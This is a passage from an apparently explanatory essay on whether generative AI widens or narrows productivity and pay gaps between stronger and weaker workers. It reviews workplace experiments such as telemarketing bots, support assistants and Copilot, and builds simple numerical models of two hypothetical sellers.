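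The debates could also count as a sequential division of labour, since ChatGPT helped with the research and the students did the harder part alone. The claim would then correctly predict that strong students gain most. The Kenyan experiment would fit too, if getting advice is one stage and acting on it is another. But nearly any advice given before the work would then count as a sequential division of labour, including the feedback from an AI coach that managers passed on to sales agents. Contrary to the claim, that feedback helped the weakest agents more than the best ones.

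### Are the tasks simply harder?

A rival explanation is that AI makes people's performance more equal on simple tasks and less equal on complex ones. Running a business and winning a debate are harder to reduce to a ready-made answer than most tasks in AI experiments.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues score tasks on four dimensions:

- how much specialised knowledge the task requires
- how clear the goal is
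- how much the parts of the task depend on one another
- how much a person needs to know about the particular situation

A task counts as complex if it scores high on at least three of them, and an unclear goal presumably adds to complexity. The milk seller's problem would probably qualify. When his supplier raises the price, he has to choose between keeping his customers and protecting his margin. His own price affects how much he should stock, and the right answer depends on who his customers are and what the shop next door sells.

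In their review, novices tend to gain more from AI on simple tasks, while the evidence on complex tasks is mixed. The finding on simple tasks fits the online experiment in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, where AI closed about three quarters of the gap between education groups on a task that needed no specialist knowledge. But the rival explanation requires stronger performers to usually gain more on complex tasks, and the mixed evidence doesn't show that. There is also less evidence on complex tasks, since over 70 percent of the experiments in the review used simple ones.

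The table compares the rival explanation with five cases. The labels for telemarketing and technical support come from the review, and the other three come from applying its criteria to the task descriptions.

| Work | Complexity | How AI helped | Who gained more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telemarketing | Simple | Found the leads before the agent's call | Stronger agents |
| Technical support | Simple | Suggested replies during the chat | Weaker and newer agents |
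| Running a small business | Complex | Gave advice on request | Stronger owners |
| Debating | Complex | Helped with preparation | Stronger students |
| Programming | Complex | Suggested code during the work | Newer and more junior developers |

Complexity correctly predicts three of the five results, but not those for telemarketing and programming. A finer scale might not help. The current one counts a task as simple whether it scores high on two dimensions or none, so technical support and telemarketing could differ in difficulty even though both count as simple. But diagnosing a payroll fault probably takes more specialised knowledge than selling a credit card. If so, a finer scale would rate technical support as the more complex job, and strong agents should have gained more there than in telemarketing.

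### Programmers at three companies

The programming result comes from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), which analysed three randomised experiments with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a developer types. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer designed and ran the experiments themselves, according to MIT Sloan. Professional programming should count as complex, because it takes specialist knowledge, each piece of code has to work with the others, and a developer has to know the company's existing software.

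Across 4,867 developers, using Copilot raised the number of completed tasks per week by 26 percent. This is the effect of use, not of access. A completed task here means a pull request, which is a package of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval is

$$26.1 \pm 1.96 \times 10.3 \approx 6 \text{ to } 46 \text{ percent}$$

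The estimate is imprecise despite the large sample, partly because developers' output varies greatly from week to week and partly because the groups' use of Copilot differed only briefly. At Microsoft, 8.5 percent of the developers with access signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders in February 2023, more than five months after the start, raised the share to 42.5 percent, but by April the company had given the control group access too.

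Recent hires and developers in junior roles were more likely to adopt Copilot and seem to have gained more from it. Cui and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and it comes only from Microsoft, because no other company supplied hire dates and job levels. They also describe these developers as having lower ability, although the data cover only their tenure and job level. A new hire may be an excellent programmer who doesn't yet know Microsoft's code. Senior staff often write less code, so a count of pull requests could miss time that Copilot saved them for other work.

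Programming is therefore only modest evidence against the complexity explanation. It may also be compatible with that explanation, if the difficulty of the part the AI helps with matters more than the difficulty of the whole job. Programming is complex, but the Copilot of 2022 and 2023 mostly helped with a simple part of it, completing a line or a short block of code. A junior developer who couldn't remember a command would get it at once, while a senior colleague would have typed it anyway.

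The result fits the claim about integration structure fairly well, since Copilot worked alongside developers and the less experienced ones gained more. It may not hold for newer coding tools, which can complete an entire task and return the code for review. Senior developers have had more practice at reviewing several hundred lines of code, which takes a different skill from accepting or rejecting a single line.

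### The ability to judge what the AI produces

A third explanation is that AI is more useful to people who can tell its good output from its bad. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most* quotes Otis and colleagues' conclusion that AI's impact "depends critically on user judgment" when the advice is open-ended.

A small calculation shows how this could produce both patterns. Suppose that an owner acts on one suggestion. A good one raises profits by $g$ percent, a bad one lowers them by $h$ percent, and the owner picks a good one with probability $p$. The expected gain is

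$$p\,g - (1 - p)\,h$$

which is positive only if $p > h/(g + h)$. With $g = 15$ and $h = 10$, the owner needs to choose well at least 40 percent of the time. Someone who does so 80 percent of the time gains 10 percent on average, and someone who manages only 20 percent loses 5 percent. If nearly all the suggestions are good, however, even a person who picks at random does well. Suggested replies about payroll software may have been closer to that case, especially since the assistant offered nothing when it had too little data.

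This explanation can't account for every result. The telemarketing agents had no AI suggestions to judge, yet the strong agents still gained most. On Taobao, where agents had to judge the AI's text, the best agents were hardly more selective than the weakest. If judgment matters, it probably matters most when the advice varies a lot in quality and a wrong choice has serious consequences.

The ability to judge AI output is also hard to separate from skill at the job. An owner who understands her customers will run a better business and be better at spotting bad advice about it. To tell the two apart, an experiment has to measure the ability to judge AI output separately, which few have done.

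In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) gave 179 students at Texas A&M University three days to learn how large language models work. Some students could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except language models. Access to ChatGPT raised scores on average. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who gained most, but what the researchers call AI interaction competence did. It covers writing clear prompts, checking and filtering the answers, and refining them over several rounds. Students with high competence gained much more than average, while those with low competence gained only slightly or did worse.

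This is what we would expect if handling AI well is a skill of its own, but the students rated their own competence in a survey before the experiment, and people are often poor judges of their own ability. The rating also combines asking good questions with recognising good answers, whereas the Kenyan owners seem to have differed mainly in the second. Competence with the tool also overlaps with knowledge of the topic, because a student who knows how to get reliable answers from a language model has probably learned something about how such models work.

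Anand and Idan randomly assigned access to ChatGPT but not competence, so students who rated their own competence highly may also have been more curious or confident. Randomly training some people to spot bad answers would be a better test. General training in how to use AI isn't enough. Among the consultants at Boston Consulting Group, those trained in prompting did worst on the task that GPT-4 got wrong.

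One intervention in the student experiment did reduce the differences in scores. The researchers gave some of the beginners a map of the main concepts and an order in which to study them. This left the students with fewer decisions about what to ask and what to do next, though it didn't teach them to judge answers. Human advisers could do something similar for business owners. David Holtz, one of the researchers on the Kenyan experiment, told Columbia Business School that some evidence suggests that adding human coaches helps people who lack the expertise to use AI's advice well.

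A follow-up in Kenya could test the explanation by having experienced local owners remove the bad suggestions before a random half of the low performers saw them. If the low performers who received the filtered advice stopped losing money, poor choices would be the likely cause of the original losses. If they still lost money, the more likely cause would be how they carried out the advice.

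## A simple model of why the arrangement could matter

A small model with two workers can cover both hand-overs and side-by-side assistance. Its numbers are invented, so it can illustrate how an arrangement could favour experts or novices, but it can't show that this happened at any company.

The two workers are Maria, now an experienced credit card seller, and Leo, who started last month. Leo is both the novice and the weaker seller.

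### A bot that finds the leads

Finding one lead takes 20 minutes of dialling, hang-ups and short calls, and the sales conversation takes another 10. Maria sells a card to 30 percent of her leads and Leo to 10 percent. Let $H$ be the minutes of screening per lead, $t$ the minutes of selling, and $p$ the share of leads who buy. Sales per hour are then

$$\frac{60p}{H+t} \;\text{ before the bot}, \qquad \frac{60p}{t} \;\text{ when the bot does the screening}$$

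| Cards sold per hour | Before the bot | With the bot | With the bot, if leads are harder for Leo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maria | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Leo | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Gap | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.45 |
| Maria's sales divided by Leo's | 3 | 3 | 5.1 |

The bot triples both workers' sales because each now spends 10 minutes per lead instead of 30. The gap between them in cards sold also triples, but the percentage gap stays the same. So a hand-over can be skill-amplifying on one measure just by saving time, even if it doesn't affect how well anyone sells.

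The bot can widen the percentage gap only by changing how the sales conversations go. The weaker telemarketing agents described a tiring run of demanding conversations, so suppose that Leo's success rate falls to 7 percent and each conversation takes him 12 minutes. He still sells 0.35 cards per hour, 75 percent more than before, while Maria sells 200 percent more. With 12-minute conversations, his success rate would have to fall below 4 percent for the bot to reduce his sales.

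A hand-over can also favour Leo. If he needed 30 minutes to find a lead, he would sell only 0.15 cards per hour without the bot. The bot would then quadruple his sales by taking over a stage he was bad at.

The calculation assumes that agents use the time they save to talk to more leads. In the theory Gans and Goldfarb (2026) present in *O-Ring Automation*, a worker who no longer has to do one task instead spends more time on the others and does them better. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews documents and so can take more care over strategy.

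Suppose leads are scarce and each agent still gets only two an hour. Maria uses the extra time to prepare and raises her success rate to 45 percent, so she sells 0.9 cards per hour instead of 0.6. Leo can't think of anything better to say and stays at 0.2. The gap now widens on both measures, although Leo's conversations are no harder than before.

### Which stage the AI takes over

Now suppose the bot does the selling and people do the screening. If each agent finds three leads an hour and the bot sells to 20 percent of them, both agents produce 0.6 sales per hour. Leo's output has tripled, Maria's hasn't changed, and her skill at selling no longer affects the result.

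Autor and Thompson (2025) build a theory on this difference in *Expertise*. They assume that each job bundles easy and difficult tasks, and that a worker must be able to do every task that machines don't. If machines take over the easy tasks, the rest of the job requires more expertise. Wages rise, but fewer people qualify, so employment falls relative to other jobs. If machines take over the difficult tasks, people with less expertise can enter the job, which raises employment and lowers wages.

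Their main example compares two kinds of clerk in the United States. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks but left them with problems that require specialist knowledge. Inventory clerks lost some of their more expert tasks and kept simpler ones, such as counting and stocking goods.

| | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Typical hourly pay in 1980 | Typical hourly pay in 2018 |
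| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

(Pay is adjusted for inflation.) Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measure the expertise a task requires by how rare and specialised the words in its description are. This measure is rough because everyday words such as "mop" also count as rare. They correct some of these mistakes using a list of words familiar to schoolchildren.

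The advertising experiment suggested that the kind of work AI takes over matters more than whether AI goes first, and the theory supports this. But the theory can't explain a gap between two people in the same job, because it assumes that Leo either can or can't do what is left of the job, and that everyone qualified for a job is equally productive.

### When the bot does more of the work

The bot affects the gap more as it takes over more of the 30 minutes, at least until it can make the sale. The table assumes that the agents' success rates stay at 30 and 10 percent.

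| What the bot does | Maria's sales per hour | Leo's sales per hour | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Half of the screening | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| All of the screening | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| All of the screening and half of the selling | 3.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Better AI could widen the gap between sellers for years, then suddenly close it once the bot can do everything and the sellers' job disappears.

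Companies might also skip some of these stages. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model work as a sequence of steps. AI can do several steps in a row, with a person checking only the final result. This saves checking time, but a mistake in any step means starting again.

Suppose a job has three steps, AI gets each one right with probability $s$, and requesting and checking one attempt takes a person 5 minutes. The expected time is

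$$\frac{3 \times 5}{s} \;\text{ if a person checks every step}, \qquad \frac{5}{s^3} \;\text{ if a person checks only the last}$$

At $s = 0.5$, checking every step takes 30 minutes and checking only the last step takes 40. At $s = 0.9$, the times are about 17 and 7 minutes. Checking only the last step is faster once $s$ passes about 0.58, so a small improvement in AI can make a company reorganise the whole job.

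Demirer and colleagues also include a hand-off cost, the time lost when work passes from one worker to another. The simple model of Maria's bot leaves this out, but a real customer might have to repeat things. If this added two minutes to every sales conversation, Maria would sell 1.5 cards per hour and Leo 0.5. Both would gain less from the bot, and Maria would still sell three times as many cards as Leo. The percentage gap would change only if one of them were better at picking up a conversation that somebody else had started. Demirer and colleagues' theory doesn't address this, because its workers are identical until they train for their jobs. It helps explain why companies change the arrangement, but not which workers in the same job gain.

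### Who keeps the job

A company may not keep both Maria and Leo. Suppose it has ten sellers like Maria and ten like Leo. Without the bot, they talk to 40 leads and sell 8 cards an hour. With the bot, each seller can handle six leads an hour instead of two, so seven people can handle all 40. If the company keeps seven sellers like Maria and still has only 40 leads an hour, it sells 12 cards an hour. Leo would lose his job, even though he would have sold more with the bot.

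Other companies may already give the two stages to different workers. *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025), an earlier draft by the same team, discusses jobs in which a long, low-skill task comes just before or after a short, high-skill one. Companies often give the long task to a lower-paid worker to avoid paying an expert for it. At such a company, a screening bot would replace the junior screeners, and a study that compared only the sellers would miss the people who lost most.

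*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) describes a similar outcome, where the top job survives but the less expert role that included the automated task disappears. The result depends on how firms recombine the remaining tasks. For example, a company could give Leo the paperwork after each sale and let Maria sell all day.

### An assistant that suggests answers

In the other arrangement, Maria and Leo find their own leads, and software suggests answers to customers' questions. Without it, Maria answers 90 percent of questions well and Leo 50 percent. Let $q$ be this share, $a$ the share of AI suggestions that are good, and $w$ the weight the worker gives to the AI, here the share of suggestions that he or she follows. If workers can't tell good suggestions from bad ones, the share of questions they answer well becomes

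$$q + w(a - q)$$

With $a = 0.8$ and $w = 0.4$, Leo improves from 50 to 62 percent, while Maria falls from 90 to 86 because she replaces some of her own answers with worse ones. If 95 percent of the suggestions are good, both improve, Leo to 68 percent and Maria to 92.

The gap is 24 points in both cases. When both workers give the AI the same weight, the new gap is $1 - w$ times the old one, or 60 percent of it here. The AI's quality determines whether Maria gains or loses, but a better AI narrows the gap further only if people rely on it more. If Leo follows more suggestions than Maria, as the weaker agents on Taobao did, the gap also depends on the AI's quality.

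(The formula describes quality, whereas the technical support agents mostly gained speed. It could apply to speed if $q$ were the share of questions an agent can answer without having to look anything up.)

Maria follows advice that is less accurate than her own answers, which may seem odd. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) instead assumes that workers know how good the AI is and use it for a task only if it is better than they are. With $a = 0.8$, neither worker would then do worse than without the AI, because Leo would let it answer everything and reach 80 percent, while Maria would ignore it and stay at 90.

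Even then, better AI doesn't always narrow the gap. Suppose one agent scores 0.9 on product knowledge and 0.2 on persuasion, and another scores 0.5 and 0.4. Their averages are 0.55 and 0.45. If AI supplies product knowledge at 0.7, the second agent's average rises to 0.55 and the gap closes. If AI supplies it at 0.9, the second agent's average rises to 0.65, and she is now ahead by as much as she used to be behind, because the two agents now differ only in persuasion.

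### When Maria can spot bad advice

Suppose Maria still follows 40 percent of the good suggestions but now rejects all the bad ones. Leo follows 40 percent of both. Let $g$ and $b$ be the shares of good and bad suggestions that a worker follows. The share of questions answered well is

$$q + a\,g\,(1-q) - (1-a)\,b\,q$$

The second term counts the good suggestions that replace a poor answer, and the third counts the bad suggestions that replace a good one. If $g$ and $b$ both equal $w$, the formula reduces to the earlier one.

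| Share of suggestions that are good | Leo | Maria | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 50% | 90% | 40 |
| 40% | 46% | 92% | 46 |
| 80% | 62% | 93% | 31 |
| 95% | 68% | 94% | 26 |

Poor advice now widens the gap, but good advice still narrows it. Even with perfect judgment, Maria gains little because only 10 percent of her answers needed improving. The gap widens only if

$$a < \frac{q_{\text{Leo}}}{q_{\text{Maria}}} = \frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.56$$

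The share of good suggestions could easily fall below a threshold like this when AI gives advice on running a small business in Kenya. The threshold rises when the two workers are closer in skill. If Leo answered 80 percent of questions well without AI, 89 percent of the suggestions would have to be good for the gap to narrow.

In this part of the model, novices gain more than experts as AI improves, unless the remaining mistakes are very harmful. If 95 percent of suggestions are good, Maria gains more than Leo only if a bad suggestion he follows does more than about 15 times as much harm as a good one does good. Harm that large is possible in tax advice, where one wrong answer can lead to a fine, but less likely in a chat about a late parcel.

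Judgment and skill don't have to go together. In their 2025 draft, Demirer and colleagues point to the music producer Rick Rubin, who says that he has no technical ability and that artists pay him for his taste. If Leo could spot bad suggestions as well as Maria can, he would reach 66 percent instead of 62 with the 80-percent AI, and would gain far more than she does. AI could therefore create a new group of strong workers who are poor at doing the job themselves but good at recognising when somebody else has done it well.

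### AI as a co-worker or a co-pilot

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) presents the published theory closest to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' claim. In its model, less knowledgeable people do routine work and take difficult problems to more knowledgeable "solvers". AI can be a co-worker that does routine work by itself, or a co-pilot that only gives advice. Their examples include a Salesforce product that finds and contacts leads for salespeople (a co-worker) and the technical support assistant (a co-pilot). Co-workers mainly benefit the most knowledgeable people, while co-pilots mainly benefit the least knowledgeable.

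The conclusion matches the claim, but the reason is different. Maria gains because a bot saves her time, while a solver gains by directing a team of AI workers. Suppose that workers can solve 42.5 percent of their problems alone, and that each question they ask takes up half as much of the solver's time as a worker spends on one job. A solver can then support

$$\frac{1}{0.5 \times (1 - 0.425)} \approx 3.5 \text{ workers}$$

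If AI makes these workers cheaper, the solver keeps more of what the team earns. This didn't happen to the telemarketing agents, because they weren't managing the bot. Ide and Talamàs also study pay across an economy, which can move differently from sales within one company.

The model's results support the simple claim less as AI improves. If a co-worker AI knows enough, the least knowledgeable people gain too, because it can also advise them. People who know exactly as much as the AI always lose, since it competes directly with them. The most knowledgeable people gain until the AI knows as much as they do, and then they lose too. Restricting AI to advice would help the least knowledgeable most, but would lower total output.

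*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds AI mistakes that people must find and correct. When AI takes over junior workers' tasks, the firm wants fewer but more knowledgeable juniors, partly because they have to check the AI's work. When AI assists juniors, the firm can hire less knowledgeable ones. With the costs from one of the paper's illustrations, the ideal recruit for a firm without AI can solve 65 percent of problems. If AI does the easiest 40 percent of tasks and gets a fifth of them wrong, the firm wants recruits who can solve 75 percent. If AI instead closes 40 percent of the gap between a recruit's knowledge and complete knowledge, with the same error rate, the firm needs recruits who can solve only 60 percent.

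That form of assistance follows the formula used for Leo, with $a = 1$. It can't make Maria's work worse, because senior experts check the AI-assisted answers and correct the mistakes. Most chat agents have no such protection, since customers see their replies immediately. The experts' time also limits when assistance is worthwhile. If explaining an answer takes an expert 8 minutes and checking one takes 3, the firm should use the AI only if it is wrong less than $1 - 3/8 = 62.5$ percent of the time.

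### Does automation favour experts at all?

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, give a reason to doubt that AI generally favours experts when it takes over tasks. They use data on American workers to simulate AI automating tasks, making people faster at them, and simplifying them so that they require less skill. In their scenario of moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28 percent, and the ratio of wages at the 90th percentile to wages at the 10th falls by 24 percent. Simplification causes most of this narrowing, while automation and greater speed have little effect on inequality.

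This fits the first calculation for Maria and Leo, in which the bot tripled both workers' sales and left the percentage gap unchanged. It also supports the other half of the claim, since suggested answers make a job simpler. But less skilled workers have been slower to adopt AI. When Althoff and Reichardt include the costs of adoption, the wage ratio falls by only 15 percent, and average wages barely rise.

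### What happens to Leo's skill

The model with Maria and Leo treats skill as fixed, although Leo is a beginner and should be improving. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), AI assistance raises output at any given level of skill but reduces the effort through which people build skill. More assistance can therefore lower productivity in the long run.

Suppose a year of practice without AI would raise Leo's share of good answers from 50 to 70 percent, but with the assistant his own ability would reach only 55. With the original assistant ($a = 0.8$, $w = 0.4$), he would then answer $0.55 + 0.4 \times (0.8 - 0.55) = 65$ percent of questions well. The assistant helps him in his first week, but after a year he does worse than if he had practiced without it. If he instead learns from the suggestions and his own ability reaches 70 percent, the assistant raises his score to 74, and he is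 better off throughout.

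## What the comparison between cases can show

In the model, Maria and Leo sell the same card to the same customers, so only the arrangement can change the gap between them. The real cases differ in many other ways.

| Task | How AI and people split the work | Kind of AI | Measure of skill | Outcome | Who gained more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selling credit cards by phone | Bot finds leads, agent sells | Scripted voice bot | Top or bottom third of performers | Unscripted questions answered | Stronger agents |
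| Technical support | Suggested replies during the chat | GPT-3, trained on the firm's chats | Past performance; time in the job | Chats resolved per hour | Weaker and newer agents |
| Taobao refunds and exchanges | Suggested messages, mainly at the start | Qwen, adapted to Taobao chats | Earlier customer ratings | Speed and ratings | Weaker agents in speed; ratings uncertain |
| Standard problems on Taobao | AI answers, worker supervises | Language model acting alone | None | Speed and ratings | Unknown |
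| Meal delivery support | Suggested replies, sometimes after a chatbot failed | Reply tool from 2021 | Time in the job | Response time | Probably newer agents |
| Sales coaching | Feedback after the call | Software that analysed recorded calls | Sales rank | Sales performance | Middle-ranked agents; weakest if a manager passed it on |
| Phone case ad, ghostwriter | AI writes, person edits | GPT-4 | Marketing expertise | Clicks | Nobody; experts did worse |
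| Phone case ad, sounding board | Person writes, AI comments | GPT-4 | Marketing expertise | Clicks | Non-experts |
| Consulting | Consultant decides | GPT-4 | Score on an earlier task | Graded quality | Perhaps weaker consultants |
| Running a small business | Advice on request | GPT-4 | Earlier business performance | Revenue and profits | Stronger owners |
| Debating | Help with preparation | ChatGPT | Scholarship; first-round score | Judges' scores | Stronger students |
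| Programming | Suggestions while typing | GitHub Copilot | Time in the job; job level | Completed tasks | Newer and junior developers |

### Does the arrangement predict who gained?

Nine of these results can test a rule about who gains. They exclude supervision, because it has no results by skill; consulting, because people chose how to use GPT-4; and coaching, because it takes place between calls. The table shows how often three simple rules correctly predict whether the gap between experts and novices narrowed or widened.

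| Rule | All nine cases | Without telemarketing and technical support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI always narrows the gap | 6 of 9 | 5 of 7 |
| Hand-overs widen it, side-by-side assistance narrows it | 6 or 8 of 9 | 4 or 6 of 7 |
| AI narrows it on simple tasks and widens it on complex ones | 6 or 7 of 9 | 5 or 6 of 7 |

The last column is the fairer test of the explanation from Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. They proposed it to reconcile the telemarketing and support studies, so those two studies can't also confirm it.

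The score for the arrangement depends on how we classify the advice to the Kenyan business owners and the debaters. If we count it as side-by-side assistance, the rule gets both cases wrong and does worse than assuming that AI narrows gaps. If we count it as a hand-over, the rule gets both right, but the same definition fails for the coaching that managers passed on. The score for complexity depends on debating, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues list as a simple task in their tables but discuss as more complex in their text.

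With so few cases, a difference of one or two means little. The count also weights a noisy result, like the one from the meal delivery company, the same as a reliable one.

The evidence for the two halves of the claim is uneven. Side-by-side assistance narrowed a gap in five of the nine cases, though the evidence for this is not always convincing. Telemarketing and ghostwriting are the only clear hand-overs with results broken down by skill level, and those results point in opposite directions.

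### What else differs between telemarketing and technical support

| | Telemarketing | Technical support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of AI | Scripted bot, probably not generative | Language model that learned from the best agents |
| Work | Persuading people to take a card | Finding and fixing a problem |
| Customers who reach the agent | Only those who showed interest | Whoever is next in line |
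| Measure of skill | Top and bottom thirds, no middle | Five performance groups, and time in the job |
| Main outcome | Answers to unscripted questions, and sales | Chats resolved per hour |
| Sample | 40 agents | 5,172 agents, 1,636 with the assistant |
| Research design | Random assignment of customers | Staggered rollout, with managers choosing the agents |

Several of these differences could have produced the contrast even if the arrangement didn't matter. The support assistant was trained on the best agents' work, so its suggestions added little to what they already knew. The telemarketing study counted answers to questions that no script covered, and weak agents are likely to struggle with such questions no matter who finds the leads. The support study mostly measured speed, and a ready-made reply saves the most time for agents who would otherwise have to look up the answer.

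A bot that finds leads has to change which customers reach the agent. That difference is part of the arrangement, so a fair test shouldn't try to remove it. But training the AI on the best agents' conversations is a separate choice that a company could make with either arrangement.

More data from either company wouldn't solve the problem. A larger telemarketing experiment would show more precisely how much strong agents gained from the bot, but not whether they would have gained from suggested replies.

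### Comparisons that change one thing at a time

Some experiments keep nearly everything the same and change the arrangement, the AI or the task.

| Work | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone case ad | How people used GPT-4 | Task and model | Comments helped non-experts; ghostwriting harmed experts |
| Sales coaching | Whether a manager passed on the AI's feedback | Job and AI | Combined coaching helped the weakest agents more than the best |
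| Legal writing | The AI tool | Tasks | One tool narrowed the gap in speed, the other the gap in quality |
| General office tasks | The task | ChatGPT and the participants | Little narrowing; the gap grew slightly on the most ambiguous task |

In the legal experiment, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) gave upper-level law students six realistic assignments. Some used Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before it answers, and others used o1-preview, a general reasoning model from OpenAI. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, Vincent AI saved time especially for the less skilled students, and o1-preview improved quality mostly for the same group. A study of either tool that measured only speed or only quality could have reached a different conclusion about who gained.

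The office tasks come from an experiment by Haslberger and colleagues (2025), in which 1,041 working-age people in the UK edited an email, assessed a policy and answered questions about a text. ChatGPT helped on average with all three tasks, but it didn't narrow the gaps between educational or occupational groups.

The arrangement, the tool and the task can each affect who gains. The advertising experiment is the best evidence that the arrangement has an effect, because the same model helped different people depending on how they used it. But the experiment doesn't support the prediction that experts gain when AI goes first.

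The two Taobao trials, which took place about seven months apart at the same company, offer the closest comparison from real workplaces. Ratings rose slightly with the assistant and fell when the AI answered first, so customers seem to have cared who answered them. But no results by skill are available from the second trial, so the comparison doesn't show how strong and weak workers were affected.

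Alibaba could test the claim directly by giving randomly chosen agents either a bot that handles the first part of each chat or an assistant that suggests replies, with the same model behind both. The aim would be to measure how differently the two arrangements change the gap between the stronger and weaker halves of the agents. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations, the company would need about

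$$N = \left(\frac{4 \times 2.8}{d}\right)^2$$

agents, or roughly 1,400 for $d = 0.3$. Adjusting for earlier performance would reduce that number. The telemarketing experiment had 40 agents, but the trial of Taobao's assistant had 5,940.

### Augmentation and automation

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call the original sales case augmentation, because the bot frees skilled agents for work that needs judgment and creativity. They call the original support case "automation of human effort", because novices can rely on ready-made suggestions.

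Many people would label the two cases the other way round. The sales bot took over a stage that people used to do, which is what automation usually means, while the support agents kept the whole job and got help with it. Wang and colleagues list the support study among cases where AI "augments human labor", since people still make the decisions and talk to the customers.

Both labels are defensible because each tool automates some of the work and helps people with the rest. The sales bot automates the search for leads, which gives agents more time to sell. The support assistant helps the agent and also writes some of the replies. The label depends on whether we look at the part the AI does or at the person who does the rest.

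The labels "automation" and "augmentation" don't reliably predict who gains. Using GPT-4 as a sounding board is augmentation by almost any definition, yet the non-experts gained most. "Automation" works better as a prediction of equal results, because people's own skill can't make much difference if they all submit the same model's work. In a writing experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023), more than two thirds of the participants who used ChatGPT handed in its text unchanged, and the gap between strong and weak writers halved.

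Economists also use "labour-augmenting" for technology that multiplies the work a person can do, as if the company had hired more people. To avoid this confusion, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) now uses "complementary usage" instead of "augmentative".

### A smaller output gap doesn't have to mean a smaller pay gap

The workplace studies mostly measure benefit as output, such as more chats, more sales or better ratings. Workers may care more about their pay and keeping their jobs.

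Suppose Ana resolves 1.5 chats per hour and Rosa, the best agent on her team, resolves 3. The assistant raises Ana's output to 2 and leaves Rosa's at 3, so the gap in output shrinks by a third. What happens to the gap in pay depends on the employer's rule. The rates here are invented:

| Pay rule | Gap in hourly pay before | Gap with the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $4 an hour for everyone | $0 | $0 |
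| $2 per resolved chat | $3 | $2 |
| $4 an hour, plus $1 for the best agent on the team | $1 | $1 |
| $4 an hour, plus $1 for anyone who resolves at least 2 chats an hour | $1 | $0 |

With a flat wage or a bonus for the best agent, the employer keeps the whole gain. None of these rules pays Rosa for the chats that helped train the assistant. Under the bonus rule, her pay would even fall if an assisted colleague overtook her.

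According to Wang and colleagues, Taobao's chat agents were independent gig workers in August 2024, and their pay depended on the number of chats they resolved, multiplied by a quality bonus. If the same rule applied during the trial of the assistant earlier that year, the tool could have changed pay mainly through the quality bonus, because agents handled about as many chats a day as before. In the supervision trial, Alibaba paid workers for eligible chats even when the AI finished them alone. The company could have kept that money without changing anyone's measured output.

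In the longer run, pay also depends on how many other people can do the job. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* found a large narrowing in performance but explicitly doesn't treat it as a prediction about wages. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) gives one reason for this caution. It associates exposure to generative AI with higher pay, especially for less educated workers, and attributes this to AI helping people overcome skill barriers. But in the occupations with the most competition for jobs, the association turns sharply negative. If AI lets many more people do a job and demand for the work doesn't grow enough, their pay can fall even as they become more productive.

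Pay can also become more equal within a job while inequality grows across the economy. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), some workers are perfect substitutes for AI, so their wage equals the price of the AI that could replace them. As AI improves, their pay falls relative to the pay of workers who complement it. The pay of another group, whose work AI doesn't replace, rises in line with total output. The model compares types of labour, not two agents in one call centre, but both changes could happen together. If an AI assistant became so good that Ana and Rosa produced the same work, the company might soon need neither of them. They would then be equal to each other, but both would be further behind the people whose work still complements AI.

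### Fewer jobs for beginners?

The support assistant raised output by 15 percent. If the number of customers stays the same, the company needs

$$1 - \frac{1}{1.15} \approx 13 \text{ percent}$$

fewer hours of work from its agents. It could get there without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer beginners as other agents leave. The assistant would then help the novices who have jobs and harm the people who never got one, who don't appear in the study's data.

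Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen find a pattern like this in payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the 40 percent of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore $1 - 0.89/1.10 \approx 19$ percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. The change has come mostly from reduced hiring, and employers have changed the number of workers more than their base pay.

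The researchers describe these patterns but don't claim that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they control for the education level of occupations, and some of the differences between AI-exposed and other occupations began before generative AI.

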